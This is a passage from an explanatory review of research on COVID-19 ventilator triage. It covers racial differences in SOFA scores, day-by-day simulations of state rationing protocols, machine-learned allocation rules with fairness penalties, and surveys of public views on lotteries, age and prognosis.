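Differences in infection alone cannot explain the Rochester results. Black patients there were also more likely than white patients to have COVID-19 (45% against 33%). But when Herington and colleagues varied the proportion of infected patients, the number of lives saved changed significantly only under the raw SOFA ranking. They suspect that local admission patterns were responsible. The city has two large hospital systems, and poorer, sicker Black patients may have gone more often to the one outside the study.

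Gershengorn, Holt and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of Disparities Associated With a Crisis Standards of Care Resource Allocation*, found no racial gap in the triage scores of 1,127 patients at two Miami hospitals. Of these patients, 29% were Black and 54% were Hispanic. The researchers used each patient's highest and lowest daily scores, since either might determine whether that person got a ventilator. After they adjusted for age, insurance and neighbourhood income, Black patients' highest scores were the same as white patients', with a margin of error of about 12% either way. Adding points for chronic illness lowered the priority of 16% of patients in each group.

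The design of Miami's rule may have helped keep scores similar across groups. It counted only a patient's most serious chronic condition, rather than adding up several, and it grouped SOFA scores into broad bands. However, the study did not simulate a shortage, and it included patients on ordinary COVID-19 wards, so it does not show that deaths would also have been similar.

#### A higher score, or a wrong one

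Equal scores can also mean unequal chances of survival. *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2021) covered 95,549 Black and white intensive-care patients at 118 American hospitals before the pandemic. The two groups had the same median SOFA score, 4, but the score overstated the risk to Black patients. In the first band of New York's rule, 4.0% of Black patients died compared with 5.1% of white patients. In its lowest band, Black patients' odds of death were 21% lower than white patients' in the same hospital.

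The kidney component seems to be one cause. It uses creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear from the blood, and Black patients on average have higher levels than white patients with equally good kidney function. Miller and colleagues found that Black patients had 9% lower odds of death than white patients with the same kidney score. The blood-clotting component was off by about as much in the other direction, so correcting the kidney score alone would not remove every difference.

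At Yale, Black patients had higher scores than white patients but did not die at a higher rate. Roy, Showstark and colleagues (2021), in *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes*, found that 11.0% of Black patients with COVID-19 and 14.5% of white patients died in hospital. Much of that difference was due to age, since the typical white patient was 13 years older. After adjustment for age, SOFA and other factors, the two groups had similar odds of dying.

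Tolchin and colleagues consider three explanations for Black patients' higher scores at Yale. Creatinine may inflate the score, poverty and discrimination may make the disease more severe, or patients may reach hospital later in their illness. They lean towards late arrival caused by discrimination in health care, because Hispanic, uninsured and Medicaid patients did not have higher scores. They call this tentative because their records had no direct information on income.

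The explanations have different consequences for protocol design. If the score overstates Black patients' risk, correcting it should both save more lives and treat the groups more equally. If Black patients really are sicker, an accurate score will still give them lower priority, and raising their priority may mean saving fewer lives overall. The Boston data look more like the second case. The Massachusetts points system predicted deaths about equally well for Black and white patients, yet it put more Black patients in the lowest-priority group.

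Replacing that system with a lottery would not clearly have helped Black patients. Riviello and colleagues found that a lottery led to more deaths overall at most levels of shortage and did not consistently benefit any racial group. In the most severe shortage they tried, in which 140 of the 244 patients went without, the points system caused 76 extra deaths and the lottery 88. Under the points system, 44% of Black patients and 29% of the others were among the extra deaths, but the comparison included only 41 Black patients.

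### Taking a ventilator away

The Rochester simulation covers only initial triage, because its records contained SOFA scores only from the start of ventilation. Under most protocols, the triage team also scores patients again after a trial period on the ventilator and may give the machine to someone else. New York's guidelines call for this reassessment after two days, after five days and every two days after that. The patient's new priority depends on the current score and whether it has fallen.

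Walsh, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline*, replayed the guideline's whole procedure day by day. Their simulated crisis began on March 31, 2020, when patients were using 95% of one hospital system's pre-pandemic ventilators, and lasted 15 days. It involved 674 patients. On average, 164 of them lost a ventilator or never got one. About 154 of these patients had a ventilator withdrawn, and only about ten were denied one at initial triage, the stage that most of the research has studied.

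Of the patients who lost or never got a ventilator under the rule, 44.4% (about 71) had survived in reality, compared with 34.8% (about 53) of the newly arrived patients who received a reallocated one. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was in the opposite direction to the one the rule was meant to produce.

A rule meant to save the most lives did this because of which patients it put in the lowest-priority group. Nearly half of the patients left without a ventilator had been on one for at least a week and had either a SOFA score of 8 to 11 or a low score that was no longer improving. New York's guidelines treat that as a failed trial, yet 61% of these patients survived. COVID-19 patients often needed a ventilator for a long time, and those still alive after a week had already survived some of the most dangerous days. The rule also chose at random within the lowest-priority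 group, so a stable patient was as likely to lose a ventilator as one who was dying.

Walsh and colleagues tried a simple fix by splitting the lowest group by current SOFA score and taking ventilators first from patients scoring above 11. Under the revised rule, 188 patients lost or never got a ventilator, up from 164, because the original rule had left ventilators with dying patients, whose deaths soon freed the machines. But only 25.3% of the 188 would otherwise have survived, so the number of potential survivors who went without fell from about 73 to 47. The researchers designed the fix after seeing how these patients fared, so it needs testing on others.

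Missing data also weakened the initial ranking. The simulation treated any missing part of a SOFA score as normal, as most hospitals would. Nearly a third of the patients in New York's top group lacked at least three of the six parts, and only 20% of those patients survived, about the same as in the lowest group. Some patients therefore got top priority because nobody had run the tests that would have shown how ill they were.

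The number of withdrawals depends heavily on whether a simulation tracks ventilator supply. *How common SOFA and ventilator time trial criteria would have performed* (2022) applied New York's rule to 884 COVID-19 patients without accounting for whether anyone else needed the ventilators. Of these patients, 742 (84%) would have gone without a ventilator or lost one. The figure was 24% in the day-by-day simulation, where the triage team acts only when supply runs out.

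A hospital would have struggled to do even that, because 29 patients lost or were refused a ventilator on the worst simulated day. Walsh and colleagues think a good triage committee could catch some of the rule's errors, but they worry that it would be hard to staff during a surge and would make decisions more subjective.

Their larger platform, which Walsh and colleagues described in May 2026, extends the method to all 2,365 patients the system ventilated that spring. It compares eight strategies: a lottery, first come, first served, New York's rule in its original and repaired forms, and protocols from Maryland, Pennsylvania, California and Saskatchewan. The strategies handle reassessment differently. For example, Pennsylvania and Saskatchewan reassess patients every three days, and Maryland on days 1, 2 and 5 and then every other day. Under first come, first served, patients keep the ventilator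 until they recover, die or move to an artificial lung.

The team has run each strategy 10,000 times, but the 2026 paper covers only the method and leaves the survival figures for separate publication, so it does not show whether the other rules share New York's problem with withdrawal. Comparisons with the Rochester study will also need care, because the platform uses Maryland's 2019 rule, which adds four points for severe illness, while the Rochester study used the 2021 version, which adds three.

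### If a patient can survive without a ventilator

All these simulations assume that patients die if they do not get a ventilator or if they lose one. Riviello and colleagues defend this assumption for Boston in the spring of 2020 because doctors there put patients on ventilators only after other breathing support had failed, and the hospitals had already added as many beds and machines as they could. The assumption is less safe for patients who were nearly ready to come off a ventilator when they lost it under the triage rule.

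If the assumption that patients die without a ventilator is wrong by the same amount for everyone, the size of the results changes but the ranking of the rules doesn't. For example, if 10% of the patients who would have survived on a ventilator would also have survived without one, every rule's advantage over a lottery shrinks by a tenth. Age bands in Rochester then save 26 more lives per 1,000 than a lottery, instead of 29. The 2026 platform includes a similar check, in which only 70% or 90% of these patients die without a ventilator.

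A more serious problem arises when some patients need the ventilator more than others. Suppose one patient has an 80% chance of surviving with a ventilator and 40% without, and another has 50% with and 5% without. A replay favours the first patient because it compares 80% with 50%. But the ventilator adds 40 percentage points to the first patient's chances and 45 to the second's, so giving it to the second saves more lives on average. Patients with low SOFA scores may be the most likely to manage on other oxygen support. In that case the replays overstate the benefit of favouring them, and the size of the error can't be measured from hospital records because every patient in the data got a ventilator.

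The records also leave out people who never reached a ventilator, including those who died at home or whom doctors judged too ill to benefit, so replaying a protocol on these records cannot show whether it would have treated them unfairly. Some recorded patients died after they or their families decided to stop treatment, so their deaths do not show that they could not have recovered. Herington and colleagues note that such decisions differ by race and may have lowered survival among white patients in Rochester.

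Researchers also cannot check the simulations against practice. The New York hospital system got through its surge by finding more ventilators. At the peak, its patients were using about 350, whereas the simulated crisis begins at 250. Walsh and colleagues mention one known case of ventilator rationing under the state's guidelines in New York City that spring.

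## Triage rules learned from data

Committees wrote the protocols tested in most of those replays, and New York's committee finished its work five years before COVID-19 appeared. A computer can also use hospital records to search for a new rule that would have saved the most patients. One research team limited its search to rules that a nurse could read off a card. Another used a neural network to weigh dozens of measurements for all intensive care patients at once, and added a fairness penalty.

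### A rule that fits on a card

Grand-Clément, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage*, used records from Montefiore, a hospital system in New York City. They modeled a patient's stay as a Markov decision process, a series of decisions in which the patient's current state and the decision taken determine the probabilities of the next state. The decisions follow New York's timetable. The first is whether to give the patient a ventilator, and the later ones, at 48 and 120 hours, are whether to let the patient keep it. Each way the stay can end carries a penalty, and an algorithm searches for the policy with the lowest expected penalty.

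Without limits on its form, the best policy may need a separate instruction for every possible patient state. Grand-Clément and colleagues instead required a small decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a priority class, at each of the three decision times. New York's rule already has this form, as slides from a talk by Grand-Clément show. The first tree uses New York's SOFA bands and also gives low priority to patients who score 0 or 1, presumably because they can manage without a ventilator. At 48 hours, patients get low priority if their score is above 11 or has not fallen. Other patients get high priority if their score is below 8 and medium priority otherwise. At 120 hours, priority also depends on whether the score has dropped by more than three points.

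To find better trees, the computer starts with the last decision and works backwards. It chooses a tree for 120 hours, then the best tree for 48 hours given that one, and finally the tree for the start. This procedure finds the best policy for an ordinary Markov decision process, but with trees it produces a good sequence that is not necessarily the best, because different patients in the same branch must get the same decision. Suppose a branch at 120 hours contains some patients with a 60% chance of survival and others with a 10% chance. Whether that branch should keep or withdraw ventilators depends on how many patients of each kind remain, and that depends on the earlier trees, which the computer has not chosen yet.

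The data covered 807 COVID-19 patients who went on ventilators between March and June 2020. At the peak, 253 ventilators were in use at once. The researchers then simulated the same period with fewer ventilators. The average results with 180 ventilators were as follows.

| Rule | Deaths | Deaths due to the shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Enough ventilators for all | 543 | 0 |
| Best policy without the tree limit | 568.5 | 25.5 |
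| Learned tree | 574.1 | 31.1 |
| New York's rule | 582.9 | 39.9 |
| First come, first served | 585.3 | 42.3 |

New York's rule, which scores and rescores patients, saved about two more people than first come, first served. The learned tree had 22% fewer excess deaths than New York's rule, a gain of about nine people out of 807. Grand-Clément and colleagues found reductions of up to 25% across the shortages they tried. The unrestricted policy, which did not have to be readable, saved five or six more people than the tree.

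The learned rule is a short tree that excludes patients with a SOFA score of 11 or more at the start, or 10 or more at either reassessment. The starting threshold is close to New York's, so the rules differ mainly at reassessment. A patient who scores 6 on arrival and still scores 6 two days later drops to low priority in New York, because the score has not fallen, but keeps the ventilator under the learned rule. Walsh and colleagues had found that New York's rule took ventilators from many such patients who went on to survive, and their fix also relied on the current score.

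According to the slides, patients who will not benefit from a ventilator are easier to identify at 48 or 120 hours than on arrival. Grand-Clément and colleagues take this as a reason to withdraw ventilators more often and refuse them less often. This advice is awkward for hospitals because many clinicians find withdrawing a ventilator harder than withholding one.

The researchers also let the computer use age, body mass index and chronic illness, and found that simple rules based on SOFA did as well. That avoided an ethical problem they had raised, that such inputs might further disadvantage groups already facing structural inequities. The finding is surprising because age predicted COVID-19 deaths much better than SOFA did at Yale, and the rules that counted age saved the most lives in Rochester. The Montefiore data may have included too few patients to show what age could add, since there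 were only 807 and each extra question leaves fewer people in each branch.

### A network that compares everyone in intensive care

Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Efficient and Fair Allocation of Healthcare Resources*, gave up the limit on complexity. In reinforcement learning, a computer makes decisions in a simulation, receives a reward or a penalty after each one, and gradually shifts towards decisions that lead to a higher total. Their simulation runs day by day and has four parts:

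- The state records the condition of the patient in each bed, using 38 features such as vital signs, the six SOFA components and chronic illnesses, and whether the patient is on a ventilator. It also keeps a running count of how many Black, white, Asian and Hispanic patients have needed a ventilator and how many have received one.
- The action is a yes or no for each bed. The number of yeses cannot exceed the number of ventilators, *C*. In the main version, a patient who has a ventilator keeps it for as long as it is needed.
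- The transition moves everyone forward one day. A ventilated patient follows the course in that patient's real record. A patient without a ventilator dies, as in the replays of state protocols. About 12 new patients arrive each day.
- The reward is one point for each patient who leaves alive and minus one for each death, with a small charge for each ventilator in use and a fairness penalty.

The computer has to estimate the Q-value of each possible action, which is the total reward to expect after taking it. With 100 beds there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to decide who gets a ventilator, far too many to score separately. Li and colleagues used a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and fed it patients instead of words. The network produces two numbers for each patient, one for giving a ventilator and one for withholding it. The Q-value of a whole plan is the sum of the numbers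 that match its decision for each patient. Free ventilators then go to the new patients with the largest difference between the two numbers.

A transformer compares all its inputs with one another, so the numbers it computes for each patient can depend on who else is in the unit. The order of the beds makes no difference. In small trials reported in a 2023 preprint by Li and colleagues, a conventional network matched the transformer with up to 12 beds but performed worse with more. At 20 beds, it needed more than a billion parameters and exceeded the computer's memory.

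### The divergence penalty

The fairness penalty compares two racial mixes, that of the patients who needed a ventilator and that of the patients who got one. It measures the gap with the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

divergence = Σ *p*ₖ log(*p*ₖ / *q*ₖ),

where *p*ₖ is group *k*'s share of the patients in need and *q*ₖ is its share of those who received a machine. The divergence is zero when the two mixes match and positive otherwise. Suppose two groups each make up half of the patients in need. If they receive 51% and 49% of the ventilators, the divergence is 0.0002. At 55% and 45% it is 0.005, and at 60% and 40% it is 0.02. It grows roughly with the square of the gap, so it avoids the sudden jumps that a penalty on the plain gap produces.

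The printed formula for the reward is

reward = survival points + μ × ventilators in use + λ × divergence, with λ ≥ 0.

The preprint lists μ as −0.1, which correctly penalizes ventilator use, but lists λ as +1,000, which taken literally would reward the network for treating racial groups unequally. Li and colleagues call the λ term a penalty, and racial gaps shrank when they switched it on, so its sign should be read as a minus.

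The weight of 1,000 has no obvious meaning, but the results allow a rough conversion into lives. Without the penalty, the network's allocation rates for the four groups imply a divergence of about 0.0014 among the test patients, for which the penalty would deduct 1.4 points a day. Saving a patient who would otherwise have died is worth 2 points, the difference between plus one and minus one. At this weight, closing that gap is therefore worth up to five lives a week, in a hospital system where about 80 patients a week need a ventilator. An ethics committee would probably want to discuss that figure.

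### Results at Northwestern

The records came from Northwestern Medicine, a hospital system in the Chicago area, and covered 11,773 intensive-care admissions of patients on ventilators between March 2020 and January 2023. The researchers trained the network on 5,455 admissions from the first 16 months and tested it on 5,271 from the last 15. The main test had 40 ventilators. Li and colleagues call this a shortage of about 50% because demand reached 85 on the busiest day. Demand was usually lower, though, and even a lottery could give a ventilator to three-quarters of the patients.

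Survival in the table is a percentage of the number of patients who would have survived with no shortage. The points rule resembles Maryland's, except that it breaks ties by age group before it uses a lottery.

| Rule | Survival | Demographic parity ratio | Share of patients given a ventilator | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 75.2% | 96.9% | 75.6% | 75.7% | 75.7% |
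| Decision tree | 76.2% | 94.4% | 75.8% | 75.1% | 75.6% |
| Youngest first | 77.2% | 86.4% | 75.7% | 81.7% | 72.9% |
| SOFA bands | 80.9% | 92.4% | 77.9% | 73.6% | 79.1% |
| Points rule | 82.0% | 90.7% | 78.3% | 74.3% | 78.8% |
| Network, no penalty | 84.8% | 86.9% | 81.8% | 72.5% | 84.5% |
| Network with penalty | 85.4% | 95.2% | 81.9% | 80.0% | 82.8% |

The network with the penalty saved the most patients and was almost as even between racial groups as a lottery. Without the penalty, it gave Black patients a lower rate than any other rule in the table, even though more patients received ventilators overall.

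The network with the penalty was no better than the points rule at picking survivors, but it saved more people because it ventilated more patients with the same 40 machines. Dividing a rule's survival figure by the share of patients it ventilated shows how well it picked survivors. Patients chosen by the network were 1.043 times as likely to survive as the average patient, compared with 1.047 times for those chosen by the points rule. The network could only have ventilated more patients by favouring those who would need a machine for a short time.

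A result in the preprint fits this explanation. When Li and colleagues allowed ventilators to be reassigned every day, survival rose under every rule, and even under the lottery it rose from 75.2% to 83.1%. A daily lottery is most likely to take ventilators from patients who stay on them for a long time, and removing one of these patients frees a machine for many days. The network still did best, at 90.5%, but its lead over the points rule narrowed from 3.4 percentage points to 2.1.

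Favouring short stays is a defensible way to save lives, but it disadvantages people who need longer treatment, and the penalty addresses that only where the disadvantage coincides with race. Black patients in these records spent an average of 5.9 days on a ventilator and white patients 4.3, which probably explains part of the racial gap in the network without the penalty. Length of stay cannot explain the whole gap, because Hispanic patients had the longest stays, at 6.5 days, and 81.7% of them still received a ventilator.

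### Why fairness seemed to cost nothing

Adding the penalty raised both parity and survival. In theory, survival should not rise if training finds the best policy each time, because the network could have followed the same policy without the penalty. The rise of 0.6 percentage points means either that the network trained without the penalty had not found its best policy, or that its reward differed slightly from the survival figure in the table. Both are likely, since training of this kind rarely reaches an exact optimum, and the reward includes a deduction for ventilator use and gives later deaths less weight than earlier ones.

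Any loss of survivors was too small to see, partly because closing the gap required few changes in who got a ventilator. At the new rates, about 53 more Black patients and 57 fewer white patients in the test data would get one, out of more than 5,000 patients over 15 months. If those people were typical of their groups, the exchange would use about 70 extra ventilator-days, out of the more than 18,000 that 40 machines provide. Death rates were also similar, at 23.6% for Black patients and 24.9% for white patients. In the invented example, where survival rates were 0.6 and 0.4, equal access reduced the number of survivors by a sixth. Here the groups had almost the same prospects once ventilated, so moving ventilators between them had little effect on how many people survived.

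Li and colleagues tried a range of values for λ, the weight on parity. Parity improved as λ rose, up to a turning point after which survival began to fall. At a weight of a million, the network's allocations were driven by equal shares and took little account of saving lives. The reported results come from the turning point. It is useful to know that parity could be improved a good deal in these hospitals without visibly reducing survival, but the researchers had picked the weight for which that was true.

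The figures also vary between training runs. Li and colleagues trained each version ten times from different random starting points, and the standard deviation of the parity ratio was 1.65 points with the penalty and 3.45 without it. The 8-point improvement is well outside that range. The gain in survival also exceeds the variation between runs (about 0.24 points), but it comes to roughly 26 survivors out of 3,900. A hospital would install a single network, whose results could differ from the ten-run average. All ten runs also used the same test patients, so the standard deviations don't show how results would vary with a different group of patients.

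It is also unclear whether the penalty works by the mechanism Li and colleagues describe. They trained some networks on decisions made under older rules, as a hospital might early in a crisis. A network trained on lottery decisions reached a parity ratio of only 91.7%. They suggest this is because a lottery seldom produces unequal allocations, so the network rarely incurs the penalty during training. But a network trained on decisions from the SOFA bands, which do favour some groups, reached only 92.2%.

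The training simulator and the test use records from the same hospitals. The test patients came later, which guards against simple memorising, but they came from the same neighbourhoods, and the same doctors decided who should go on a ventilator. Only 12% of the admissions involved COVID-19. Where racial groups differ more in length of stay or chance of survival, parity would reduce overall survival more. Results can also vary greatly between places. The youngest-first rule did poorly in this test, but in Rochester, where a third of patients had COVID-19, ranking by age saved more lives than any state protocol.

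Equal ventilator rates are also only one definition of fairness. The penalty is based on who received a ventilator, not who survived, and Li and colleagues report survival only for all patients combined, not by race. If Hispanic patients, who had the highest death rate at 28.1%, receive ventilators at the same rate as everyone else, a smaller share of them will survive. A max-min rule applied to survival would give them more ventilators. The penalty also did not protect the roughly 7% of patients who belonged to none of the four groups.

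### The decision tree at a second hospital

The Montefiore team's tree had outperformed New York's SOFA bands at Montefiore. In Li and colleagues' comparison, however, the tree saved only one percentage point more than a lottery, while the SOFA bands saved almost six points more.

The test's design put the tree at a disadvantage. Li and colleagues used a version that considers body mass index and age as well as SOFA, although the Montefiore study had found no benefit from the additional inputs. Their main test also forbade taking ventilators away, so the reassessment trees had no effect, although the Montefiore team had found that patients who would not benefit were easiest to identify at reassessment. The preprint reports results with daily reassessment, but not for the tree. The tree also has only two priority classes and breaks ties by time of admission. If most Northwestern patients fell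 into the same class, the rule was close to first come, first served.

Even so, the result is a reason for caution about learned rules in general. The tree's thresholds came from one hospital system's COVID-19 patients in one spring, when two-thirds of those on ventilators died. At Northwestern a quarter died, most of them from causes other than COVID-19. A committee's rule can also be wrong for a new disease, as New York's was, but it is not fitted to the peculiarities of 807 people. Nobody has yet published the network's results at a hospital outside the Northwestern system, so it has not had a comparable test.

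### Can staff read the rule?

A triage officer can memorise the Montefiore tree. A doctor who disagrees with a decision can check the SOFA score, find an error and have the decision changed, and staff can explain the reason to a family in one sentence. Grand-Clément and colleagues argue that guidelines must be interpretable for staff to accept and use them under stress.

Nobody can check the network in that way. A patient's priority depends on 38 features of that patient and of everyone else in the unit, so the same person might get a ventilator on Monday and be refused one on Tuesday without any change in condition. Priority also depends on supply. Li and colleagues had to train a separate network for each of 85 possible numbers of ventilators, and a hospital that received five more machines would have to switch networks. Each took less than half an hour to train, which makes the approach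 more practical. The Montefiore tree has the opposite fault, because it applies the same thresholds whether the hospital is short of five ventilators or a hundred.

It is uncertain how much survival a hospital gives up by using a readable rule. At Montefiore, the loss was five or six deaths among 807 patients. At Northwestern, survival was 3.4 percentage points higher with the network than with the points rule, or about 135 more people saved in 15 months. But that lead came from favouring short stays, and none of the readable rules in the comparison took expected length of stay into account. A points rule that did might close part of the gap. Li and colleagues also tried a simpler network that scores each patient alone. Its survival rate was 83.4%, 1.4 points above the points rule. The other 2 points of the lead appeared only with the network that compares patients with one another.

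Both methods need data before they can produce a triage rule. A version of the network trained on only the first three months of the pandemic still reached 83.7% survival and 94.6% parity, but those months ended in mid-June 2020, after New York's worst weeks.

#### Race as an input

The Montefiore tree does not use race, but it can still treat racial groups differently because SOFA scores differ between them, and it cannot correct this. The network receives race as one of the patient characteristics, along with the running counts, which show which groups have had less than their share so far.

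Two patients might need the same ventilator and have identical records, except that one is Black and the other white. The penalty favours the Black patient if Black patients have received too few ventilators so far, and the white patient if the counts are later reversed. This evens out the rates over time, but it makes each patient's chance depend partly on the race of people treated earlier. Supporters could reply that a rule that ignored race gave Black patients ventilators less often, and that someone goes without whatever the hospital decides. That may not persuade the patient who is refused, and American law limits such uses of race.

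A modeller could instead use race only during training, to calculate the penalty, and withhold both race and the running counts from the trained network. The network would have to reach similar rates through other features, such as by giving less weight to a kidney score that overstates Black patients' risk. Li and colleagues did not test this design, so we do not know how much parity or survival it would sacrifice.

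### Language models as triage officers

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked several prominent large language models, none of them trained for rationing, to choose between patients who needed a transplant, and compared the answers with people's. The models weighted the patients' attributes very differently from people. They also rarely expressed indecision, even when offered a coin flip, whereas people often could not decide. This matters for triage because most state protocols use a lottery when patients rank equally, and a model that always picks someone would replace the lottery with a preference that nobody chose. Training the models further on a small number of human decisions often brought them closer to people in both respects.

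In emergency departments, where triage decides who is seen first, *From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias* (2025) found that language models predicted urgency substantially better than older machine-learning methods, especially when given similar past cases. But the models tended not to assign the highest level of urgency, and many favoured some demographic groups over others. Newer models have replaced the ones in both studies, and neither study involved ventilators. A hospital considering such a model would need to run the same kind of test on its own patients, varying race and other personal details while keeping the medical facts fixed.

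## Surveys and experiments on what people think is fair

Researchers who built allocation models mostly chose the fairness weights and tolerances themselves. Another way to set them is to ask people to choose between allocations, then work out which weights would explain their choices. Market researchers have long used this method, called preference elicitation, to find out what customers value in a product.

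### Working out a weight from choices

Few people can say how many survivors they would give up for a more equal result, but most can say which of two results they prefer. Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, used such comparisons to recommend policies for rationing critical-care beds. They describe each policy by a list of measures *m*₁, *m*₂, …, such as the share of patients who survive or the share of the oldest patients who get a bed. They assume that a person's utility, or satisfaction with a policy, is linear in these measures:

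utility = *w*₁*m*₁ + *w*₂*m*₂ + … + *w*ⱼ*m*ⱼ.

The formula is a social welfare function whose weights the computer has to infer. The weights are zero or more and add up to 1.

Each answer rules out some weights. Take four invented policies with only two measures, efficiency and fairness, each scored from 0 to 100.

| Policy | Efficiency | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 80 | 50 |
| 3 | 50 | 80 |
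| 4 | 0 | 100 |

The utility of a policy is (1 − *w*) times its efficiency plus *w* times its fairness, where *w* is the weight on fairness. Someone who prefers policy 2 to policy 3 must have a *w* of 0.5 or less, because policy 3 scores higher at any larger weight.

Johnston and colleagues also allow for mistakes in people's answers. The policy a person prefers may have a slightly lower utility than the other, as long as these errors add up to no more than a set limit across all the answers. With an error of 6 points, a preference for policy 2 over policy 3 shows only that *w* is at most 0.6.

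To recommend a policy, the computer finds the lowest utility each policy could have under the weights that are still possible. It then picks the policy with the highest guaranteed utility. Before any questions, *w* could be anything from 0 to 1, and policies 2 and 3 both guarantee 50 points.

The computer chooses the next question by the same worst-case reasoning. For every pair of policies it could show, it works out the guarantee that would follow each possible answer and notes the lowest. It then shows the pair for which that lowest figure is highest:

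max over pairs, min over answers, max over policies, min over remaining weights, of utility.

Suppose, ignoring errors, that the computer has a person choose between policies 1 and 2. If they choose policy 1, their *w* must be below about 0.29, and the guarantee rises to 71. If they choose policy 2, their *w* could be any larger value, and the guarantee rises only to 59. A choice between policies 2 and 3 raises the guarantee to 65 whatever the answer, so the computer presents that pair instead.

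The procedure is designed to find a good recommendation rather than an exact weight. It favours balanced policies when it has little information about the person. Before the person has answered any questions, a policy's worst case is its lowest measure, so the computer picks the policy whose lowest measure is highest. This is a max-min rule, which the person did not choose.

### Twenty-five policies for critical-care beds

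Johnston and colleagues tested the method on 25 policies that they simulated with British data from April to July 2020. Each policy used a randomly drawn rule to score patients on their age and how many days they had waited, and the patients with the highest scores got the free beds.

Sixteen measures described each policy's results. Two of them, life-years saved and overall survival, measured efficiency. Twelve gave the survival rate and the chance of getting a bed in each of six age groups. The last two measured how much those rates varied between age groups. Participants did not see these two because they are hard to interpret, but the computer used them.

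The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each answered ten questions chosen by the method and ten chosen at random, with three unrelated puzzles between the two sets. Half started with the random questions. The computer then recommended one policy based on each set of answers, and the participant chose between the two policies. After the researchers removed careless and repeated responses, 193 people remained.

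Of these, 38 were indifferent between the two recommendations, in some cases because the policies were identical. Among the 155 with a preference, 94 chose the policy from the adaptive questions and 61 chose the one from the random questions. A gap that large would be unlikely if the two sets of questions worked equally well.

The result supports the questioning method, not any particular fairness weight. Ten answers leave many combinations of 16 weights possible, and Johnston and colleagues do not claim that either recommended policy was a participant's favourite among the 25. They compared the method only with random questions, so other methods might do better.

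On the ten adaptive questions, 128 participants each gave a unique pattern of answers. Johnston and colleagues take this as a sign that people's preferences differ too much for one policy to suit everyone. But inconsistent answers would also produce unique patterns. If two people had the same values but each departed from them in one answer out of ten on average, they would agree on all ten questions only about 14% of the time. Inconsistency would be understandable, since participants compared 14 figures for each policy and took an average of 6.5 minutes for the whole questionnaire, or less than 19 seconds per comparison.

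The sample was 82% white and 61% male, and 78% of participants were under 40. Only 6% were between 50 and 69, and the study lists nobody older. Age was the only patient trait in the simulation, so mostly young participants were judging how to divide beds between young and old. Johnston and colleagues used age alone because they had no survival data by age and race together. Participants therefore could not express a view on race, disability or occupation.

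### A lottery or a committee

A simpler experiment tested whether people accept a procedure at all. In *Lottery or Triage?* (2025), Thomas, Roope and colleagues surveyed 15,380 adults in 14 countries between November 2020 and May 2021. Everyone read about a clinic with 500 doses of COVID-19 vaccine for 1,000 nurses. A random half read that the clinic would draw names from a container, and the rest read that an independent committee of physicians would pick the nurses it believed would benefit most. Respondents rated the procedure they read about from 0 (strongly disagree that it is appropriate) to 100 (strongly agree).

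The lottery averaged 37.3 and the committee 61.2, a gap of 23.9 points with a margin of error of about 2.7. The committee scored higher in every country, but the lottery's scores varied far more, from 21 in Chile to 62 in India. In India the gap was 7 points and could have been due to chance. In the United States, where a Pittsburgh hospital system rationed COVID-19 drugs by weighted lottery, the lottery scored 49.6, higher than in any other rich country surveyed.

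The wording favoured the committee because it did not mention that physicians might misjudge who would benefit. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that a more candid description might have narrowed the gap. The lottery in their experiment also replaced medical judgement altogether, whereas Emanuel and colleagues had recommended a lottery only for patients with similar prognoses.

Support for lotteries was higher in studies that offered them as a tie-breaker. In *Which factors should be included in triage?* (2020), Wilkinson, Zohny and colleagues asked 763 British adults to choose between two patients who needed the same ventilator, or toss a coin. About half tossed the coin when the patients' chances of survival were 51% and 49%, and 65% did when the patients were 72 and 71 years old.

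Some people resist using chance to choose between patients, even when they consider them equally deserving. Thomas and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which most of the Dutch students said that two patients were equally deserving, but only 17% would toss a coin to choose between them.

Emanuel and colleagues did not specify how close two survival chances must be to count as "similar", but these answers suggest a cut-off. At least 72% of Wilkinson and colleagues' respondents chose the patient with the better chance when the gap was ten percentage points or more. *Race and resource allocation*, a survey of American and British adults, found that 71.9% did so for a 10% difference, while 82.7% tossed a coin when the chances were equal. For most people, the cut-off seems to lie between two and ten percentage points. Doctors can rarely predict survival that precisely, so if they followed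 a rule with a cut-off in this range, they would often mistake errors in the score for real differences.

### Age, prognosis, disability and occupation

Large majorities in the British survey favoured patients with better survival chances, patients who would need the ventilator for less time (88% to 94%) and, in most comparisons, younger patients (71% to 79%), even when both patients had the same life expectancy. Most respondents also prioritised a healthcare worker over a similar patient who worked from home (63%) and a parent of three young children over someone without dependants (80%). Because each question varied only one trait, the survey can't show how much lower a chance of survival people would accept to treat a younger patient or a healthcare worker first.

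Keßler and Krumpal (2025), in *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage*, asked 1,998 people in Europe and North America to choose which of two patients should get the only ventilator. They randomly varied eight traits of the patients, so they could estimate how much each trait changed a patient's chance of being chosen, averaged over the other traits.

| Trait | Change in chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
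|---|---|
| 50% chance of survival instead of 20% | +18.6 |
| 80% chance of survival instead of 20% | +29.9 |
| Aged 50 instead of 25 | −11.5 |
| Aged 75 instead of 25 | −28.3 |
| Has children | +9.4 |
| Vaccinated | +7.7 |
| Does volunteer work | +3.8 |
| Overweight | −3 |
| Has a disability | −1 (could be chance) |

In the table, being 75 instead of 25 reduces a patient's chance of being chosen about as much as having a 20% chance of survival instead of 80%. A 25-year-old with a 20% chance would therefore be chosen about as often as a 75-year-old with an 80% chance. A planner who wanted to save the most lives would choose the older patient, but one who counted life-years would rate the two almost equally. If they survived, the younger patient might expect 55 more years and the older one 12, which makes their expected gains 11 years and 9.6.

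The same figures cast doubt on the linear utility that Johnston and colleagues assumed, which gives every percentage point of survival the same weight. Raising survival from 20% to 50% added 18.6 points, but raising it from 50% to 80% added only 11.3.

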